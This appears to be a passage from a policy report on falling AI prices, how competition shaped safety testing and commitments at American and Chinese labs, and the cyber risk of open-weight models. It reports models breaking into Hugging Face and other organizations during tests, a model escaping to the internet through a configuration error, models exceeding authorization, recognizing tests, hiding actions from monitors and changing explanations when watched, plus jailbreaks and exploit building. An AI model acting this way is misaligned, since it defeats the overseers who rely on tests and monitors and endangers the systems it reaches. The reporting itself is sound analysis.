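Other researchers find much faster falls because they follow the cheapest way to reach a given score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark, including the tokens a model uses for reasoning. For the models that gave the best value, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year between April 2024 and November 2025.

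Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 13 each year. In its example, OpenAI's o3 answered about 81 percent of the questions on the science test GPQA Diamond correctly at 30 cents per question, and less than 18 months later Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. Few customers save that much, because they would have to switch to the cheapest model every time a new one came out, and developers may train models specifically to do well on the tests.

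| What stays fixed | Price measured | Period | Change per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | Down 7% | Zhu |
| Ability, across the market | Per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | Down about 40% | Zhu |
| Benchmark score, best-value models | Per benchmark run | April 2024 to November 2025 | Down 80–90% | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Benchmark score, cheapest model | Mostly per question | Since 2023 | Down about 92% | Epoch AI |
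| Nothing (whatever model is best) | Per benchmark run | April 2024 to November 2025 | Up 3 to 18 times | Gundlach and colleagues |

Companies can complain about rising AI bills while prices collapse because using the best model keeps getting more expensive, as the last row shows. The best models are larger and write much more text before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues find that roughly half of the progress on GPQA Diamond came with higher spending on each test.

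The price of a completed task depends on how many tokens the model uses, which price lists don't show. Lv reports a Chinese brokerage's estimates that in early August V4 Flash cost about 65 percent less per token than Luna but only 57 percent less per task. V4 Flash must therefore have used about a quarter more tokens for the same work. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the number of tokens an agent uses varies widely between tasks, and even between attempts at the same task. Using more tokens did not make success more likely.

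The cost of a task can vary greatly between models. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), agents that answered questions about data cost $8.46 per task with GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with a GLM model from Zhipu, at October 2026 list prices. Splitting the work among several agents multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4, depending on the group of models.

Nobody yet knows how fast the average price of a completed task is changing. Zhu's first version reported a result, but the November version withdraws it because the token counts all dated from July or August 2026, so they couldn't show whether models had come to use more or fewer tokens over time.

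### How much rivalry contributed

Gundlach and colleagues try to separate the effects of efficiency and competition on prices. Competition among hosts already keeps open-model prices close to the cost of running the models, so if the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls faster for closed models, the difference probably reflects shrinking profits. To estimate the effect of better software and model design, they divide the fall in open-model prices by the fall in hardware prices, which gives a factor of three each year.

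These factors multiply, so their shares of the fall must be compared using logarithms. A factor of three accounts for about two-thirds of a fivefold fall (log 3 ÷ log 5) and about half of a tenfold fall. Hardware and competition together account for the rest. If this is right, competition directly lowered prices less than better software and design did.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a rough estimate of the factor, 3.22, with a 90 percent interval from 1.54 to 6.75. At the low end, better software and design would explain about a quarter of the fall or less, and at the high end most or all of it.

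Zhu's monthly figures help show which companies' competition lowered prices. In 2025 the price of a given ability fell mostly in three steps, when new models came on sale. DeepSeek's R1 contributed more than any other model to the February step, but small, cheap OpenAI models accounted for most of the May and September steps. Multiplying the size of each step by each model's share of it suggests that four OpenAI models account for roughly a third of the whole decline and R1 for about 7 percent. These estimates are rough because, as Zhu warns, the shares don't have to add up, and because the index counts a little-used model as much as a popular one.

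OpenAI may have priced those models low because of DeepSeek, but it also had to compete with Google, and it had announced the cheap reasoning model o3-mini a month before R1 appeared. Competition inside China was at least as strong. Chinese companies cut prices by 90 percent in 2024, when they were competing mostly for Chinese customers, and DeepSeek's cut in May 2026 put pressure on ByteDance and Tencent first.

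The best evidence that competition between the countries lowered prices comes from July 2026, when OpenAI cut the price of Luna from $6 to $1.20 three weeks after launching it. Efficiency improvements are unlikely to have made the model five times cheaper to run in that time. American customers were moving to Chinese models, and Ars Technica attributes the price cuts to competition to keep them. Google and SpaceXAI were also putting pressure on OpenAI, so even this cut was not purely a response to China.

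Efficiency therefore probably explains about half of the fall in the price of a given ability, or somewhat more. Competition mattered less, and until 2026 most of it was between companies in the same country. But separating efficiency from competition understates China's influence, because some of the efficiency came from methods that Chinese laboratories had published.

The rivalry between the governments can also push prices up. American export controls are one reason DeepSeek has so few chips, and a company that can't add capacity has to raise prices or turn customers away when demand grows. This is partly why Luna became the cheaper choice during office hours in Beijing.

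## Whether competition shortens safety testing and loosens commitments

AI companies compete on speed as well as price, and every week of safety testing delays a release. Competition has clearly led some American laboratories to weaken their safety commitments. The evidence that it has shortened their tests is weaker, because they have other reasons to test faster. Several of them also stopped training or held back models during a price war in August and September 2026, so competition doesn't always determine what they do.

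### How rivals could weaken testing

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory earns an extra $50 million a week while it has the best model. If no rival is close, four more weeks of testing only postpone this income. But if a rival will release a better model in 12 weeks, the extra testing cuts the laboratory's time in the lead from 12 weeks to eight and costs it $200 million.

A rival's release can also make delay less useful for safety. Delaying a model that could help someone make a biological weapon protects people as long as no other model offers the same help. Once a competitor releases a similar model with weaker safeguards, the delay prevents less harm, but the laboratory gives up just as much by waiting. Even a laboratory that cared only about safety might then have less reason to wait.

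A price war could make this worse by leaving less money for safety work. Suppose safety checks add 10 percent to the cost of serving customers. A company that keeps 60 cents of every dollar of revenue would then keep 56 cents, but a company that keeps 10 cents would keep only one. This effect is mostly theoretical so far. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't mention low prices when they explained the changes to their safety policies, and DeepSeek's reported margin of 82.9 percent suggests that a company can charge little and still have money for testing.

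Competition can also raise standards. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. It hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies would copy one another's precautions. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

### Telling competition from other causes

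A laboratory that automates its tests may learn as much in a week as it used to learn in months, so shorter testing isn't necessarily worse. It would be more worrying if the laboratory dropped some tests, or tested an unfinished version of a model and then released a different one.

Safety testing may get worse for reasons unrelated to rivals, because it is expensive and the science behind it is unsettled. The best evidence that competition is responsible would be a laboratory that tested less whenever a rival was about to release a model and more when it had a comfortable lead. Laboratories don't publish the records that would show this, so most of the evidence is what employees, testers and executives have said. Companies have reasons to give flattering explanations, so an admission that rivals influenced a decision is more convincing than a denial.

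### OpenAI's testing time

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days (summarized in Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). The newspaper relied on eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had days to evaluate o3, a much more capable model.

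Windows Central quotes one person who knew about the testing of OpenAI's o3 and blamed commercial demand: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that another tester called the change reckless and said this was the time to be more cautious.

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two problems with OpenAI's safety testing that matter more than how many days it lasts. OpenAI had said it would test for misuse by having experts train a model further on dangerous material to find out how much it could help a determined attacker, but it had reportedly done this only with older, weaker models. The safety report for o3-mini included a result for GPT-4o on one biological task, but none for newer models. OpenAI also tested "checkpoints", intermediate versions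 of models still in development. A former technical employee called this bad practice, though OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models.

Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to its automated tests. The company also had a technical reason to test faster. According to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), advances in reasoning let it improve models with less new training, so it released them more often. A company that releases several models a year can't spend six months testing each one.

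Automation explains some of the difference between GPT-4 and o3, but not why OpenAI hadn't run the special misuse tests on its newer models. The report is therefore reasonable evidence that testing got worse, and the testers' comments suggest commercial pressure was partly responsible.

### Outside testers in 2026

A year later, some outside testers similarly complained that they got days instead of weeks to study a model before its release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They were comparing days with weeks rather than months, so their account doesn't show that OpenAI's testing time had shrunk again.

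Testers also had problems that more time wouldn't fully solve. Several testers often had to share one connection to a model and soon reached its usage limit. Bigger tests were expensive because they used more computing power. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that a harder hacking test would require him to buy information about unpublished software flaws. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

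The models had also become harder to test. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organization METR, told Axios that models cheated more and were learning to recognize tests. A model that recognizes tests could pass them and still behave badly in ordinary use.

Chan said the deadlines are short and access is limited because companies let outside testers in voluntarily. Testers "have to stay on their good side", he said. Competition gives a company a reason to hurry testers, who can't object because they have no right of access. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, another testing organization, thinks testing just before release is too late because a dangerous model could do harm while its developer is still training it.

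### Late reports at Google and xAI

Other American laboratories released models before they published safety test results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the early release as experimental. About three weeks later, it published a model card, which summarizes a model's tests and limitations. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one in August.

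A laboratory that publishes its report late may still have finished testing before release. But people used both models for weeks before outsiders could check what the developers had found. Neither delay shows what part competition played, although a company in less of a hurry could have delayed the release until its report was ready.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

On April 15, 2025, days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities the company looks for and the safeguards it requires when it finds them. A model has "High" capability if it could make existing dangers much worse, for example by helping a novice create a known biological weapon. It has "Critical" capability if it could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions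 of dollars in damage.

The revision let OpenAI change its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI's reason was that such a release could raise the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised to confirm that the danger had really changed before it adjusted anything. It would also have to:

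- conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- announce the change publicly
- keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to prove it.

OpenAI wrote that it included the last condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". The condition would stop laboratories with similar clauses from undercutting one another forever, because each would have to keep stronger safeguards than the least careful laboratory. But if that laboratory had almost no safeguards, the others would need only slightly more. Protection therefore has to come mainly from the promise not to increase overall risk, and OpenAI's own leaders decide whether the company has kept it. The company's safety group can only advise them, though the board can reverse their decisions.

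Critics, including Future of Life Institute president Max Tegmark, objected to the clause, according to Fortune (2025). The clause shows that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its safeguards, but it doesn't show that the company weakened any. OpenAI would have to disclose publicly if it used the clause.

OpenAI also made a change in the revision that did not concern rivals. It removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk through other measures, such as limits on political campaigning with its tools.

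### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a stronger promise than OpenAI and later withdrew it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of causing a catastrophe without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The version Anthropic published on February 24, 2026, does not include that commitment.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reports. In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had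 both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor.

Anthropic withdrew the pledge because it expected pressure to choose between pausing and falling behind its rivals, a situation that it conceded "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds. In biology, for example, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and its results were ambiguous too. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

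Some of the safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to build. A RAND Corporation report described its highest level of protection against theft as "currently not possible". A company that had promised to pause until it reached that level might have had to pause indefinitely, even without competitors. Anthropic had hoped governments would help by this stage, but found them more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

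Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* links the timing of the rollback to threats from the US Department of Defense. The link is weak, because that dispute was about how the military could use Claude, and Anthropic did not give in.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published with the research organization GovAI, shows that the old pledge was less firm than many people believed. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version extended this exception to any developer about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

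Williams and Freund add that the new policy did not weaken any existing safeguard. Anthropic kept its security controls and its filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. It promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to try to match a rival's better safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost. Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to admit the limits of a promise than to leave in place one it won't honor, but they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports.

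Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. One is when it has, or is about to have, a model that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the risk is contained. But the promise ends once Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead. Similarly, in Armstrong's model, when everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader takes fewer precautions as its advantage shrinks. Anthropic admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to be sure which case applies. In April it added that it might pause in other circumstances.

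This is the clearest case of a laboratory loosening a commitment because of competition. But Anthropic's commitment was about future models, and loosening it did not weaken the company's testing or protection of existing ones.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

Six months later, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused internal work on August 7 on Astra, an upcoming model that might have reached Critical capability in hacking, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

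On August 18 OpenAI said it had also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for models it was preparing to release. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company's largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that teams would have to wait "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements.

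OpenAI's new monitoring requirements added about 20 percent in computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). One part of the system flags suspicious behavior for automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI designed the system to raise an alarm within 30 minutes.

An existing commitment may have contributed to the pause. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to stop developing any model with Critical capability until it had worked out suitable safeguards. But it began rewriting the framework just as its models were approaching the thresholds. OpenAI describes the new safeguards as tougher than the old ones. Outsiders should still compare the two versions, because a company that changes its rules when they start to constrain it could also be loosening them.

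OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It moved training into environments with no internet connection, had teams of AI agents try to break out of them, and fixed the flaws the agents found. It resumed training its most capable models on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI described the new arrangements on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

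The Press Trust of India dated the September incident to the 20th, so this pause lasted 11 days at most. Adding the two weeks in August brings the total to less than four weeks. China lagged by about half a year, so OpenAI could stop for that long without losing its lead over China. American rivals were a greater threat, but Anthropic had also slowed some of its own work.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and stopped using some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

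Companies also held back finished or nearly finished models. In September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. Mark Zuckerberg said the same month that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He was also implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together, so he had a reason to present Meta as careful.

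The laboratories mostly paused training after harm had occurred, but they delayed releases before any known harm to the public. Anthropic had also limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview without waiting for an attack. The laboratories seem to have been more careful about what they sold than about what their models could do during development. This gap is serious because the models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a safety test.

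The pauses show that competition doesn't force a laboratory to ignore a danger that has become obvious. They are weaker evidence about dangers that nobody has noticed yet, which testing is supposed to find. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the two organizations had not checked this.

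OpenAI also launched GPT-6 Astra in September, only weeks after pausing work on it. In one internal test of how models use computers, the share of bad outcomes fell from 18.8 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 percent with Astra. But Tom's Hardware reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and that the model sometimes changed its explanations when it recognized that someone was watching. A more cautious company might have waited until it understood this better, though OpenAI said that Astra still struggled to hide its reasoning during complex tasks.

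By November, OpenAI's safety measures covered the whole process from training to release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolating models during research, monitoring them closely when employees use them, and guarding against misuse after release. This suggests OpenAI had accepted Hobbhahn's point that a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it.

### Testing at Chinese laboratories

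Chinese companies must test a chatbot before offering it to the public, regardless of what their rivals do. The government's 2023 measures require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination and violations of privacy. It requires companies to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample and refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless questions.

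Competition can't easily weaken these tests, because a company that skips them may lose permission to operate. But they mainly check what a chatbot says, so a model could pass them all and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

Chinese laboratories have published much less about that kind of danger. The Future of Life Institute graded seven companies in July 2025 and found substantial testing for dangerous capabilities at only three of them: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its overall grades were low for everyone, and they changed somewhat by December:

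| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Zhipu | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Alibaba | Not graded | D− |

The institute campaigns against superintelligence. Its grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a laboratory that tests carefully but publishes nothing will do badly. The institute cautioned that voluntary rules and public disclosure are less common in Chinese business, and that Chinese companies rely less on self-regulation because the state already regulates them. By December, Zhipu and DeepSeek had the same grade as Meta and xAI, so nationality doesn't explain the grades very well.

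Some Chinese laboratories paid more attention to dangerous capabilities in 2026. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3 for security reviews, and Moonshot and Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of their newest models. ByteDance set up an Alignment & Preparedness team to study the risks of more capable systems, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. China's proposed export ban added a legal reason for caution to the moral one.

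None of this shows whether competition has made Chinese laboratories test less. They published so little about dangerous capabilities in earlier years that outsiders have no baseline for judging their current testing.

### American or Chinese rivals

The main decisions show how rarely American laboratories blamed China for changes in their own safety work.

| Date | Choice | Rival pressure | Stated reason or trigger |
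|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI gives testers days to evaluate o3 | Google, Meta and xAI in most accounts; DeepSeek in one | Automated tests are more efficient |
| April 2025 | OpenAI lets itself adjust safeguards | Any developer that releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | A rival's release could raise the risk to the world |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Unnamed competitors "blazing ahead" | Pausing alone could leave less careful companies in front; tests are inconclusive |
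| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training and work on Astra | Similar developments at unnamed developers | Hugging Face break-in; Astra's hacking ability |
| August 2026 | Anthropic stops using riskier training environments | None named | Its models had broken into three organizations |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | None named | A research model reached the internet |
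| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | None named | The model didn't reliably stay within its limits |
| September 2026 | Meta says it delayed a Muse model | None named | Safety and security concerns |

Accounts disagree about which rivals pressured OpenAI to shorten its safety tests. The Decoder and City AM name Google, Meta and xAI, while TechBriefly emphasizes open-weight competitors such as DeepSeek. The explanation that names the American companies is better supported, although DeepSeek had released R1 only three months earlier and could easily have added to the pressure.

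The August pause is unusual because an OpenAI executive argued for more caution because of the prospect of competition. Jakob Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said there was an urgent need to improve safety and "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". He didn't say whether he meant American or Chinese developers.

Companies have been much more specific about China when talking to the government. In March 2025, a month before the report about its testing, OpenAI warned American officials of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", according to Abiri. A company that wants lighter regulation has a stronger argument if it cites competition from China rather than from Google, because American rules would bind Google too.

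If most of the pressure to shorten safety testing comes from other American companies, the United States could relieve much of it by requiring all of them to run the same tests. No company would then lose customers to an American rival because it tested properly. The rule would not reduce pressure from China, and that pressure probably grew during 2026 as customers moved to Chinese models.

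## Whether open releases undo caution elsewhere

When a laboratory holds back a dangerous model, it protects people only until another laboratory publishes one with the same abilities. In hacking, that protection has been brief. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit serious software flaws by itself. In August, the Chinese laboratory Zhipu (Z.ai) published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that nearly matched Mythos Preview on one test. Security teams found a great many flaws in 2026 but were still struggling to fix them in October.

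### What survives publication

Most of a closed model's safeguards stop working, or depend on someone else, once the weights are public.

| Safeguard | In a closed model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model learns to decline dangerous requests | Copies still decline, but users can undo the training |
| Filters | Separate software blocks dangerous requests and answers | They work only where a host chooses to run them |
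| Account monitoring | The developer looks for suspicious use and bans customers | Hosts can watch their own customers, but nobody watches private machines |
| Staged access | Trusted users get the model first | Possible only before publication |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Impossible for downloaded copies |

Only refusal training is part of the model itself, so it is the only one of the five that users download. Anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

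A developer can also try to leave a dangerous skill out of the model, as Moonshot and Tencent did when they reduced their models' hacking abilities. This should last longer than refusals, because users can't unlock a skill the model never learned. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) calls for the United States to develop better ways to remove such skills and to build guardrails that users can't easily strip out. Hacking skills are hard to remove, though, because repairing software requires much of the same knowledge as breaking it.

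### How Chinese models handle dangerous requests

Refusals still matter in open models because many users never modify what they download. The US government's testing center, CAISI, reports in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. It usually refused even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into complying.

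But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI asked it to work as an agent on 10 tasks that involved building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Its refusals seem to have depended on whether a request sounded malicious. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such work either.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models CAISI tested, and in more detail, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so this result doesn't show that they would help anyone make a weapon. The model did better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent reads. None of the publicly known attacks worked, and attacks that CAISI's software tailored to the model took longer to succeed than with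 other open models.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, while the American models had their usual filters switched on. Zhipu's own service might block more requests than the downloaded model did. The comparison is fair for someone choosing between a downloaded model and an American API, but it may make Zhipu's training look worse than a comparison without filters would.

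### The UK study of hacking skills

AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, against earlier closed ones. It gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The easiest tasks suited people with technical training but little security experience, and the hardest required security experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

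The models also attacked simulated networks, which required planning and carrying out a long series of steps. One was the 32-step company network that AISI later used to test Kimi K3. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Open model | Test | Closed models for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | About equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
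| GLM-5.2 | 32-step network | About equal to Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short tasks | About equal to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32-step network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's estimate of four to seven months comes from this. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to 10 months behind. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence, partly because it has fewer of those tests. A model might also stall either because it can't hack the next machine or because it loses track of a long plan, which makes the results harder to interpret. The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

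AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. They were also cheaper to run. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The study covers only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. An open model that is four months behind in hacking could be much further behind in biology, or not behind at all. AISI also cautions that the result can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

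### Whether an open model has matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the restricted release of Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Adding a lag of four to seven months gives a date between early August and early November. In June, Andrew Strait, an AISI official, estimated the lag at perhaps five to seven months, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

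Sivesind (2026) had already reported in *Alert* on July 1 that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Mythos at finding certain kinds of flaw. It was too early to say the same of hacking in general, because turning a flaw into a working attack is harder than finding it. On ExploitBench, which tests this harder step with flaws in the Chrome browser, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Mythos Preview 57 percent.

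GLM-5.3 came much closer. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that Zhipu announced it on August 14 and said it would delay the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Anthropic later ran the model on ExploitBench and counted only complete, working attacks. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could be due to chance.

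Anthropic wants compulsory tests for open models, so it has a reason to emphasize what those models can do. But it also sells access to closed models, so it has little to gain from announcing that a free one is nearly as good.

GLM-5.3 compares less well on broader measures. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, combines several hacking tests. If that lag counts back from August, GLM-5.3 was level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. For *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, the security firm Hacktron asked five models to adapt a known attack to work on a realistic copy of a website. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in about six. GLM-5.3 failed after more than 20 hours, and two other Chinese open models never completed the first step.

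The closed models in Hacktron's test were newer than Mythos Preview, so the test doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview. Together, the results suggest that an open model had nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits by late August, but probably not at hacking overall.

### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic and OpenAI gave large companies and government agencies early access to their models so that they could strengthen their defenses, according to Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026). A few years ago, some of the biggest technology companies and open-source projects might have reported a couple of dozen critical flaws a month, but they now typically report about 600.

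The most alarming discovery was in PHP, a programming language that about 70 percent of websites use. People had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible, but nobody could make it work until researchers used new models from OpenAI and Google. The PHP Foundation announced two critical flaws on October 21. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that details of the attack had leaked before the repair was ready, that volunteers were doing much of the work, and that the first repair didn't cover older versions of PHP. The head of the internet company Cloudflare said attempted attacks rose from thousands to millions.

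GLM-5.3 had been public for weeks by then. Much of the defenders' success also came from newer closed models, so it shows the value of continued early access more than that of restricting Mythos Preview in particular.

Security fixes can help attackers. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before the updated browser reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 those changes and asked it to attack the version people were still using. With about $1,000 of computing power, it built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. This worked on all six Firefox releases between September 17 and October 26, taking 12 to 48 hours each time, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report. The same approach failed on Chrome after about $100,000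 of attempts. Mozilla closed the hole on October 27, after Epoch AI warned it.

A head start therefore helps most when software makers can deliver repairs quickly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said repairing PHP was too slow and manual for the number of flaws he expected in the coming months. He suggested that governments might have to repair other people's servers.

### How much harm an open release adds

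Defenders of open models argue that critics should count only marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing tools. A criminal who can't download GLM-5.3 may still misuse a closed model. In October, Mother Jones cited a report that hackers had attacked 400 financial institutions in Latin America with help from models made by Anthropic, Moonshot and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Anthropic and SpaceX mostly keep their best models closed.

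Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, applied this argument to Mythos Preview. He wrote in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the model's weights had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had changed. By October 30, after the PHP flaws and several reported break-ins, he was less comfortable. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by his view but says he is "nervous about it". He now expects an expensive period of adjustment for the software industry.

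The record so far partly supports him. Days after the PHP announcement, Hacktron saw many attempted attacks but no convincing public evidence of successful ones on a large scale. It suggests this is because criminals risk prison and can't easily turn stolen data into money, and because open models still aren't good enough to adapt the attack to each website. The second reason would no longer hold if open models kept improving. A few months without reports of widespread break-ins is also weak evidence, since victims may not have noticed them yet.

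Another problem with measuring marginal risk is that each release changes the baseline for the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals carry out 100 successful attacks a month, and that the first open model with a new hacking skill raises this to 130. A second, equally capable model might add only two more, so its developer could truthfully say that the release did little harm. Marginal risk is therefore a good argument for publishing a model only if others have already matched it.

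Openness also helps defenders, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its July break-in. Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster says in Hall, *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, that some companies give special access to researchers who study defense, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Open models can be used without anyone's permission, but that helps attackers too, so which side benefits more depends on who acts faster.

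Outsiders can inspect an open model too. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without asking Zhipu for access, and AISI says that it needs a model's weights for some of its own safety research. But if testers find a danger, they can't remove it from copies that people have already downloaded.

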